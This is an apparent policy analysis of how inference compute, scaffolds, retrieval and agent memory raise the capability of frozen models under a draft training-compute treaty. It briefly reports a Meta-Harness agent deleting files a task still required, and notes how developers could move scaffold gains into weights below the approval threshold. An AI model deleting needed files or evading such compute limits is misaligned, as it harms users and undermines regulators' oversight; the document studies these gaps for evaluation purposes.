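The result depends heavily on how much people use the model. If U is 16% of T, the small model can use about 258 times as much inference for the same total. If U is 22 times T, it can use only about 16 times as much. With light use, the small model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium problems. With heavy use or on hard problems, the larger model usually did better. This result is probably the source of Caparelli Piochi's statement that small models can outperform models fourteen times their size. The statement omits the condition that the small model must already solve the problem some of the time. The larger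 model also gave only one answer per problem, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would have gained from the same methods.

If a training limit rules out the larger model, a developer may be willing to use far more inference compute than the formula allows, even if training the larger model would be more efficient. For a regulator, the failure on the hardest problems is therefore more reassuring than the efficiency comparison.

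*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with search, a model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a set of competition maths problems, and a model with 7 billion beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two such sets. The best method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. These results also rely on trained verifiers and short answers, so they are weak evidence about long research projects.

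Models have also become better at revising their own work. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that prompting alone rarely got a model to correct its mistakes, and even their specially trained model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. They expected later models to learn to revise in ordinary training. The AISI researchers let newer models keep submitting answers without telling them whether any were right. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks with at least one correct submission rose by 12.7 percentage points after the first try, and the models generally kept a correct answer once they found it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

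### What recent models gain from more tokens

The same experiment measured how models perform with far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The weights stayed fixed, and the software summarised earlier work when the input grew too long. The table shows the average gain across the six models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the token budgets grew by very different amounts.

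| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

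The weak-looking result on TerminalBench came from a budget increase of only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, all six had stopped improving before the usual limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

Some of the largest gains are on hacking tasks, where a model can tell at once whether an attack has worked. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models completed about 8% of the tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. One simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million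 tokens.

It is less clear whether these gains stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026 and reports no plateau. Increasing tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill. The later experiment, however, found plateaus in two of five models on the corporate network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

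By contrast, telling a reasoning model to think step by step now adds little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 very hard science questions, asking each model every question 25 times. Adding "Think step by step" raised the average score by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. Answers took 20% to 80% longer. Among models without built-in reasoning, the instruction raised Gemini Flash 2.0's average score by 13.5% compared with answering directly, but it made some models less consistent on questions they would otherwise have got right.

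The old prompt has lost nearly all its benefit, probably because reasoning models already do what it asks. The loss therefore doesn't mean that longer reasoning has stopped helping.

### Ord's objection about cost

Toby Ord agrees that more inference improves results, but thinks people underestimate how much compute the improvements require. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart in which scores on a maths competition rose in a nearly straight line with inference compute. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Ord points out that each equal step along the chart's horizontal axis multiplied the compute by the same factor.

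Ord read the chart as showing that 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. If the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of inference, each additional ten points makes an answer about 2.2 times as expensive. An answer that costs $1 at a score of 20% would cost about $2 at 30%, $46 at 70% and $100 at 80%, so the last ten points add more to the cost than all the earlier ones together. Brown and colleagues found similar curves with repeated sampling. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than repeated attempts would, but he couldn't confirm this from the chart.

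Ord's main example is o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. At its highest setting, o3 scored 88%, compared with 32% for o1. It used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 at its low setting, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned that version of o3 for the benchmark, so not all the improvement came from inference. In April 2025, Ord reported that the estimated cost of o3's low setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and inferred that the high setting cost about $30,000 per puzzle.

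One reply is that such prices fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Ord assumed a factor of about 4. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

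That reply is somewhat weaker under a limit on training, because much of the saving comes from newly trained models such as GPT-5.2, which has different weights from o4-mini. A frozen model would still benefit from cheaper chips and more efficient inference software, but Ord estimates that the price of computation falls by a factor of only about 1.4 a year.

How steeply returns seem to diminish also depends on the measure. Unlike a benchmark score, the length of task a model can complete has no ceiling at 100%. In AISI's hacking tests, it grew sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens. Returns still diminished, but much less steeply than on the maths chart.

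### Different exchange rates for different kinds of training

Under Ord's earlier rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, so inference must increase by more than the pre-training it replaces. But in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If so, a company that the draft agreement prevented from doing 100 times as much reinforcement learning could get the same improvement by using ten times as many tokens at inference.

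The estimate comes mainly from comparing slopes on OpenAI's charts, which have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI accepts that more inference often seems cheaper for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it, but doubts the size of the ratio because better training methods can make reinforcement learning far more efficient. The ratio also doesn't apply to every task because, as Epoch AI notes, reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before.

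### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure the rate directly by training a family of models on the same kind of data with the same methods, using for example 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. They would then give each model more and more inference tokens until its score stopped rising. If the 10²⁴ model eventually matched the 10²⁵ model's ordinary score, the number of extra tokens would give the exchange rate for that task. If it levelled off below that score, more inference could not replace the missing training, at least with that software. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of OpenAI's two open models is a start, but two models can't show whether the rate stays constant as the gap in training compute grows.

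The tasks would have to include long research projects, because short questions with known answers are a poor measure of progress towards superintelligence. The model would also have to choose its final answer without using a hidden answer key, except on tasks where a real user could check the result. The researchers would need to try several ways of using the tokens, because a score can level off due to a time limit, a poor summary of earlier work or a model that keeps submitting the same answer.

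Such tests would be expensive, and AISI considers it an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones. If they can, a regulator could estimate before release how much capability users might get from a frozen model. Otherwise, a training limit would need a margin for gains that nobody has yet measured.

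## Tools and scaffolds around the same model

Extra tokens help little if the scaffold, the software around a model, wastes them. A scaffold that deletes earlier work or returns garbled output can leave a capable model repeating the same steps, and fixing it can raise the score while lowering the cost. The gains vary greatly between benchmarks, and many changes that look sensible make a model perform worse.

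### One pass through an agent's loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold first builds the model's input, called the context, from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model then writes an action, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The scaffold checks the command's format, runs it on an isolated machine and adds the output to the context. If the command fails, the model can use the error message to write a corrected command on the next pass. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when it reaches a limit on time or steps.

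*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) includes a log that shows how each step can go wrong. An AI agent repeatedly rewrote the scaffold around Claude Opus 4.6, tested the new versions on the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2, and recorded its explanations for failed runs. Some failures began with the context. An instruction to clean up before finishing apparently led the model to delete files that the task still required. Other failures came from the returned output, where fragments of the scaffold's internal markers led the model to stop using its tools.

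The check at the end of the loop also wasted steps. When the model declared a task finished, the scaffold showed it a checklist and required it to confirm. But any command the model ran to check its work cancelled the declaration, so the checklist came back. Some runs spent another 15 to 40 steps or more verifying a task the model had already solved.

A strong AI agent with full records of earlier failures still struggled to fix these faults. Its first six rewrites all scored below the starting point of 64.4%, and two of them fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. The seventh left the loop unchanged. Before the first pass, it ran a single command to find out which files, programming languages and installation tools the machine had, and added the results to the prompt. This took about 80 lines of code, saved the model two to four exploratory steps, and gave the best result so far. One task is worth 1.1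 points, so some of the smaller changes in score could be due to chance.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

One of the clearest recent comparisons uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, scores efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it divides a typical human's number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit.

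ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September 2026 results on non-public games. ARC Prize ran the same model in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
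| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to play and lets it write notes to itself and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the earlier part of a long conversation instead of dropping it, which OpenAI calls compaction. Neither feature contains any knowledge of the games.

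The improvement didn't come from using more compute for inference. The best scores under the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the adapter added 36 points when both used the maximum setting and 80 when both used the low setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra in the adapter still scored 34 points higher than it did in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast, and they used 49% fewer tokens on games that both set-ups solved.

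Two features of the benchmark complicate the comparison. ARC Prize tests each set-up only once, which may explain odd results such as Astra doing worse at the low reasoning setting than with no reasoning. The scoring also squares efficiency, so a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than a typical human would score about 63%. Some of the gap could therefore reflect wasted moves in games that Astra finished.

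ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons because it gives every model the same interface, so differences in score reflect the models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses: Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The new model therefore accounts for 55 points of the difference and the adapter for the other 37.

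OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and used compaction, and that it used a sixth of the output tokens. Under the Standard harness, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to figure out the game again before every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same effect.

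According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the Standard harness for ranking models, but a poor reason to use it for deciding what a particular model can do. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but the Standard harness removes that reasoning from view.

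For a regulator, most of the adapter's effect is therefore a gain that ordinary users already have, rather than one that someone might discover after a model's release. The risk is that an evaluator tests the model in a generic scaffold, records the lower score and underestimates a system that millions of people are using. ARC-AGI-3 is no longer very useful for measuring this effect in the strongest models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%, so a better scaffold could hardly raise their scores.

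### One model in many coding scaffolds

*Meta-Harness* opens with a much larger claim, that changing the scaffold around a fixed model can produce a sixfold difference on the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues did not measure this themselves but cite *SWE-bench Mobile* (Tian and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can develop mobile apps. The figure can't support a general estimate of what scaffolds add, because it comes from one benchmark and a ratio means little without the scores behind it. Going from 2% to 12% and going from 15% to 90% are both sixfold improvements.

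Lee and colleagues' own comparison on TerminalBench-2 is more informative because it gives the scores. Most come from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | – | 13.9% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | – | 29.8% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Goose | – | 35.5% |
| Found by automated search | 76.4% | 37.6% |
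| ForgeCode | 81.8% | – |

The best scaffold scored 1.4 times as high as the worst with Opus 4.6 and 2.7 times as high with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Both gaps are about 24 percentage points. These differences are large, but well short of sixfold.

The top scores are also the least reliable. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished parts. Several teams tune their scaffolds to this particular benchmark, and the automated search selected its scaffold on the same 89 tasks used to report its score. Lee and colleagues checked that scaffold for answers to specific tasks, but a scaffold can suit a benchmark in subtler ways. On Opus 4.6, the scaffold found by the search also leads Terminus-KIRA by the equivalent of less than two tasks.

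The table offers little evidence that elaborate scaffolds perform better. Claude Code, a commercial product from the company that makes both models, came last on Opus 4.6 and second to last on Haiku 4.5. Terminus-KIRA, which its makers describe as minimal, beat it by 17 points on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 4.5, Claude Code also lost to Mini-SWE-Agent, a pared-down successor to SWE-agent, which in 2024 gave language models purpose-built commands for viewing and editing code. Claude Code has to support many kinds of programming work, so a low rank on one benchmark doesn't make it a bad product. But evaluators can't find out what a model can do simply by picking the most sophisticated scaffold on the market.

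A scaffold that works very well on one task may do nothing for another. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, researchers built scaffolds for three of its public games and then tried them on the others. One scaffold took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The first result shows that the model could play such a game when someone supplied the right strategy. It does not show a general improvement, because much of the intelligence came from the scaffold's designer.

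### Many agents on one problem

A scaffold can also divide a task among many copies of a model. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. One agent coordinates the project and starts several lines of work, each with its own coordinating agent. Those agents can call on others to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof, and reviewer agents check the reports. The agents share a file system and exchange messages. They run on commercial versions of Gemini that were not specially trained for the system.

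Epoch AI tested the system in May 2026 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest level, and entered the problems itself so that the developers couldn't see them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly relies on, had scored 19% in Epoch AI's usual set-up. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that at least one earlier system had.

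Dividing up the work does not explain all of the 29-point difference. Epoch AI's usual set-up limits tokens, whereas the co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or calls and could spend up to 48 hours on a problem. In the AISI inference experiment, using ten times as many tokens added about 12 points on a small set of FrontierMath problems without a team of agents. The co-mathematician can also hand a proof to Gemini Deep Think, a system that reasons for longer than the base model. A fair test of the scaffold would give one agent the same tools, total tokens and access to Deep Think.

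Individual solutions show more clearly what the tools contributed. On a problem about tiling, the system turned the core of the question into a logic puzzle and ran a standard solver on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder. They could also run code, but their set-up made it difficult to develop and test a larger program. On a problem in representation theory, a branch of algebra, the system looked up the exact wording of theorems in published papers. The models working without the literature used more general theorems and couldn't match the theorems' conditions to the problem.

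Adding reviewers can introduce new failures. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, repeated review sometimes pushes it towards a version whose flaw the reviewer no longer sees. This can happen because each rewrite gives the reviewer another chance to miss the flaw. If each rewrite of a wrong proof has an independent 10% chance of getting past the reviewer, the probability that a wrong version passes within ten rewrites is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. More rounds of review then make a false approval more likely, unless someone limits the number of rounds or adds a different kind of check.

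The opposite failure is that the agents never agree. The writer keeps revising, the reviewer keeps rejecting, and the reasoning contains more and more invented material. Zheng and colleagues say that false agreement is relatively rare, but that models frequently disagree despite the team's measures. Early users learnt to recognise when work had got stuck this way and to trust it less. These problems explain how extra agents could lower a score, but the FrontierMath test did not vary the number of agents, so it can't show how often this happens.

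### Whether training absorbs the gains

Some researchers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, because developers train new models to do what scaffolds did for earlier ones. Chain of thought is the best precedent, since users once had to prompt models to reason step by step and reasoning models now do so unprompted. If developers train other scaffolding methods into models in the same way, those gains will come from changes to the weights, which a weight-based definition covers.

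In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed this process while training a single model. They gave image-inspection tools to a 7-billion-weight model that takes both images and text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions about pictures. At intervals they tested the model with and without the tools. The tools' advantage peaked at 6.4 percentage points after 125 training steps and later fell to 3.6.

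The gap could shrink without the model absorbing anything if accuracy with tools fell, and that accuracy did decline after its peak. Cui and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the model on the same data without tools. They took the questions that the original model got wrong alone but right once it saw a tool's output, and measured absorption as the share that the copy trained with tools could now answer unaided but the copy trained without tools still got wrong. Where the image the model received still contained the needed detail, this share peaked at 19% and then fell to 14%. Ordinary training with tools thus transferred some of the benefit, but the model later lost part of it.

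Where the detail was missing, the share stayed at about 2%, which is no more than noise. Models usually shrink an image before processing it, which can erase small print. A tool that works on the original image can still read the print, but training can't teach a model to read letters that aren't in its input. When Cui and colleagues supplied those images at higher resolution, the model absorbed the tool's benefit almost as well as it did for the other questions.

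The same distinction applies outside vision. A calculator works out something that already follows from the question, so a model could in principle learn to do without it. A search engine that returns this morning's news supplies information that a model could not have learned in earlier training, and so does a command that lists the files on a particular machine. The environment snapshot that helped Opus 4.6 also supplies this kind of information. Better models may need fewer steps to find out what is on a machine, but they will always need some way to inspect it.

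Absorption works much better when developers aim for it. Cui and colleagues' method gradually withdraws the tools during training. When the model requests a tool that is no longer available, it must predict what the tool would have returned, and it is rewarded for matching the real output, which the software computes but hides from it. This raised the share of absorbed questions to 42%. The model averaged 74.3 across 11 benchmarks without tools, compared with 70.8 for a copy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also ran 3.6 times faster than with tools. Models that still used tools did better on some tasks, including one benchmark for reading text in images.

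Some of the improvement credited to a tool may come from training. Cui and colleagues cite a study of models that learn to crop and zoom into images, which attributed over 70% of the improvement to better vision without the tool. In another, researchers replaced the cropped images with text placeholders during training, and the models did about as well. When a company advertises the benefits of a new tool, some of those benefits may therefore come from the training that accompanied it.

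This training would also fall well below the draft agreement's threshold for approval. Cui and colleagues ran 600 training steps with 512 attempts each. If an attempt averages 5,000 tokens, generating and training on all of them takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold. The same procedure on a model with 100 billion weights would take about 10²¹ FLOP. A developer could therefore build a successful scaffold around an old model and transfer part of the benefit into its weights without needing approval.

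Newer models can also do some of a scaffold's work without having absorbed any particular tool. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra an isolated machine to run code on while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. Human designers once had to supply such tools. Here the scaffold only had to provide a place to run them, though they would have been useless without it.

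### A test across generations of models

*Tool-to-Self* covers one small model during one training run, while the claim about absorption concerns successive generations of large models. The evidence on large models is thin and doesn't show the expected decline in gains from scaffolds. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for Astra at its maximum setting, although the games were different and Astra had almost reached 100%. On TerminalBench-2, switching from Claude Code to Terminus-KIRA added 6 points for Haiku 4.5 and 17 for the stronger Opus 4.6. Those two models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a new generation.

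A proper test would run several generations of models from one developer in several generations of scaffolds, with every combination included. For each model m and scaffold s, researchers would calculate

gain(m, s) = score of m with s − score of m with a minimal scaffold

If newer models learn in training to do what a scaffold does for older ones, the gain from that scaffold should shrink with each new model. New scaffolds could still produce large gains for new models, because designers move on to problems that the latest models can't yet handle alone. For a treaty that freezes training but leaves old models in use, the most important result would be the oldest model's score in the newest scaffold, because developers could not retrain the old model to build in what the scaffold adds. Developers rarely publish this score because they have little commercial reason to go back to an old model.

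Every combination would need the same token budget and several runs. The tasks would have to be new, and hard enough that the best combination scores well below 100%. Researchers should report results separately for tasks where a tool supplies missing information, since absorption can't be expected there. They would need each model's weights, because a company can change the software behind an online service without telling its users.

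Researchers need to design the minimal scaffold as carefully as the sophisticated ones. If it discards earlier reasoning that newer models learnt to rely on and older models never used, the newer models will appear to gain more from any scaffold that keeps it. Researchers could check for this by running two minimal scaffolds, one that keeps a model's earlier reasoning and one that discards it.

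## Retrieval and persistent memory

A scaffold can also keep a store of text that keeps growing after the model's training ends. People can add documents to give the system more facts, and the evidence that this helps is solid. The system can also add notes on its own work, which may let it improve from week to week with the same weights, though the evidence for this is mixed.

### From document to answer

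To prepare for retrieval, software cuts documents into passages, and a small separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings. When someone asks a question, the small model converts it in the same way, and the software finds the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It adds them to the main model's input along with the question, and the main model writes its answer from that input.

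Suppose a software company announces a security flaw on Monday, months after a developer finished training a model. An administrator adds the announcement to the system's retrieval store, and on Tuesday the system can answer questions about the flaw without any retraining. Deleting the announcement removes that knowledge.

Any language model can use retrieval this way, because the passages are ordinary input. RETRO, a design from 2022, instead builds retrieval into the network, with extra layers that developers must train to read the passages. By Davidson and colleagues' upper estimate, adding these layers to a finished model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would use 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the draft agreement's limit on post-training. Pasting the same passages into the unchanged model's input would need no permission.

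### What retrieval adds

RETRO's datastore held 1.75 trillion tokens, but its designers used it only to measure how well the model predicted text. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao et al., 2024) was the first study to test a datastore of that scale on practical tasks, with retrieved passages placed in the model's input. A larger datastore reliably improved results on tasks that depend on knowledge.

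Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, measured how much training compute retrieval can replace. They trained five models with budgets from 5.6 × 10²¹ to 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, then let each one search the datasets it was trained on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, retrieval had an average compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 4.9. The gain was 7.2 for the second-smallest model and 2.9 for the largest.

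The draft agreement would allow training of the largest model in the series. With retrieval, that model matched the estimated score of a model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the agreement would ban. This estimate is less certain than the others because it extends the curve beyond the largest model.

Fang and colleagues also added retrieval to Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta, and the benefit varied enormously between tasks.

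| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.5% | 74.0% |
| Math-500 (competition maths) | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| GPQA (very hard science questions) | 30.6% | 34.8% |

Wikipedia contains the answers to many SimpleQA questions, so a good search often finds the answer itself. GPQA questions require more reasoning, and retrieval raised the GPQA physics score by 7.7 points but the chemistry score by only 2.2 and the biology score by 0.5. Some of the gain on other tests could come from finding the test questions, since 14% of MMLU and 32% of Math-500 appeared in the datasets. When the researchers removed passages that overlapped with the questions, the MMLU gain hardly changed and the maths gain shrank but remained.

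Much of the benefit of retrieval comes from text the model has already seen. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion weights and compared a store of new documents with a store of training documents. The training documents provided 72% to 92% of the benefit. However, these benchmarks do little to test knowledge of events after training.

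Singh and colleagues also found that small stores gave most of the gain. In the median case, one token of stored text per model weight gave 91% of the largest improvement they saw, and stores up to 20 times as large added little more. A small store could still lack the page needed to answer a rare question.

Having the right documents is often not enough. One benchmark simulates customer service at a bank and gives the agent about 700 policy documents to search. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that even the best models complete only about 40% of the tasks when the relevant documents are already in the prompt. The agent also has to learn how to apply the policies, and memory built from experience might help with that.

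### Learning from attempts

Suppose an agent has to message everyone in a simulated address book. The address book returns contacts in pages of five, and the agent reads only the first page, so an automatic check marks the task as failed. The scaffold shows the model a record of the attempt and its result, and prompts it to write a short lesson. The model writes "request further pages until one comes back empty". The scaffold saves this note and adds it to the model's input on later tasks.

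Dynamic Cheatsheet, an early system of this kind, has the model rewrite its whole collection of notes as it goes. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the model attempts a task, reviews the attempt under a second prompt and drafts new entries under a third. Ordinary code then adds these entries to the collection, so the older ones are not lost. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the model.

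*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and other apps. All runs used DeepSeek-V3.1 with fixed weights. The average score was 42.4% without memory, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5% with ACE. But ACE had first practised on separate training tasks. Without that practice it scored 56.1%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare.

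Neither system received correct answers on AppWorld, but both received feedback on whether their code had run. Without such feedback, memory could lower scores. On a test of labelling items in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% without memory, 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 67.3% with ACE.

ReasoningBank, a third system, draws lessons from both successes and failures, using a language model to judge which attempts succeeded. *MemGuard* (2026) tests it on long sequences of tasks with four different models. The models with ReasoningBank gradually overtook the same models without memory, as one would expect if the lessons become more useful as they accumulate.

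Tablan and colleagues report some of the largest gains. They ran 97 of the simulated banking tasks four times each with Mistral Large, whose weights stayed fixed. All versions of the agent could search the policy documents. Compared with an agent without memory, an agent that learnt only whether it had succeeded had 1.6 times the success rate, and one that also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure had 2.6 times the success rate. The agent that received these corrections solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

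These figures overstate how much the notes would help on unfamiliar tasks, because the agent was given the same 97 tasks in every round. If it was corrected in the first round, it could partly reuse the answer in the second. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Skills written by people and by models

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that an agent can open when a task requires it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills prepared by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 18.9 in cybersecurity, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where training data contains little of the relevant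 know-how.

The average is probably too high for ordinary work. While building the benchmark, reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the test conditions, which removed some of the cases where skills don't help.

Three of the combinations also had to write their own skills before starting each task. Their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-prepared skills had raised the rates by 18 to 25 points. Some agents failed to open what they had written, and some of the files contained mistakes stated with confidence. The agents had no earlier attempts to learn from, so this tested what a model can write down in advance.

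*Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) shows a similar gap in an agent that did have experience. The agent was far better at using good information than at producing it. The notes it accumulated raised its score by 4.6 points. In a separate check, supplying information about each character's structure raised the score by 24.4 points.

### How memory goes wrong

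A lesson stored in an agent's memory can be wrong and still look well supported. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products, which counts how many separate attempts led to the same lesson. One lesson with a high count was to keep requesting pages until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand. They now consider a signal of correctness or age the most important missing part of their system, and would not let it run unattended without one.

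Summarizing a model's notes loses detail, which can lower its score. In one AppWorld run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw Dynamic Cheatsheet cut 18,282 tokens of notes to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored without notes. Jayaram and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its full set of 191 lessons raised the score by 9.5 points, but a 12-rule summary raised it by only 2.9. Three-quarters of the lessons came from a single attempt each, so a summary would probably drop them as unimportant.

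Repeatedly rewriting a model's memory can damage it, even when every example the model learns from is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the repeated updates.

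They also let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps, with newer models and the maximum reasoning setting.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high by chance, so measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline. The final scores are a better guide. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher with memory than without it, GLM 5.2 had gained nothing, and the other two scored 10 points lower.

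Keeping full records of earlier attempts avoids the rewriting problem. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving past interactions in the input worked better than dedicated memory systems. But records eventually become too long for the input, and they cost money long before that. The 191 lessons in IBM's test increased the tokens used per task by 78%, because the software sent them again at every step. A long list can also make a weaker model perform worse. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task.

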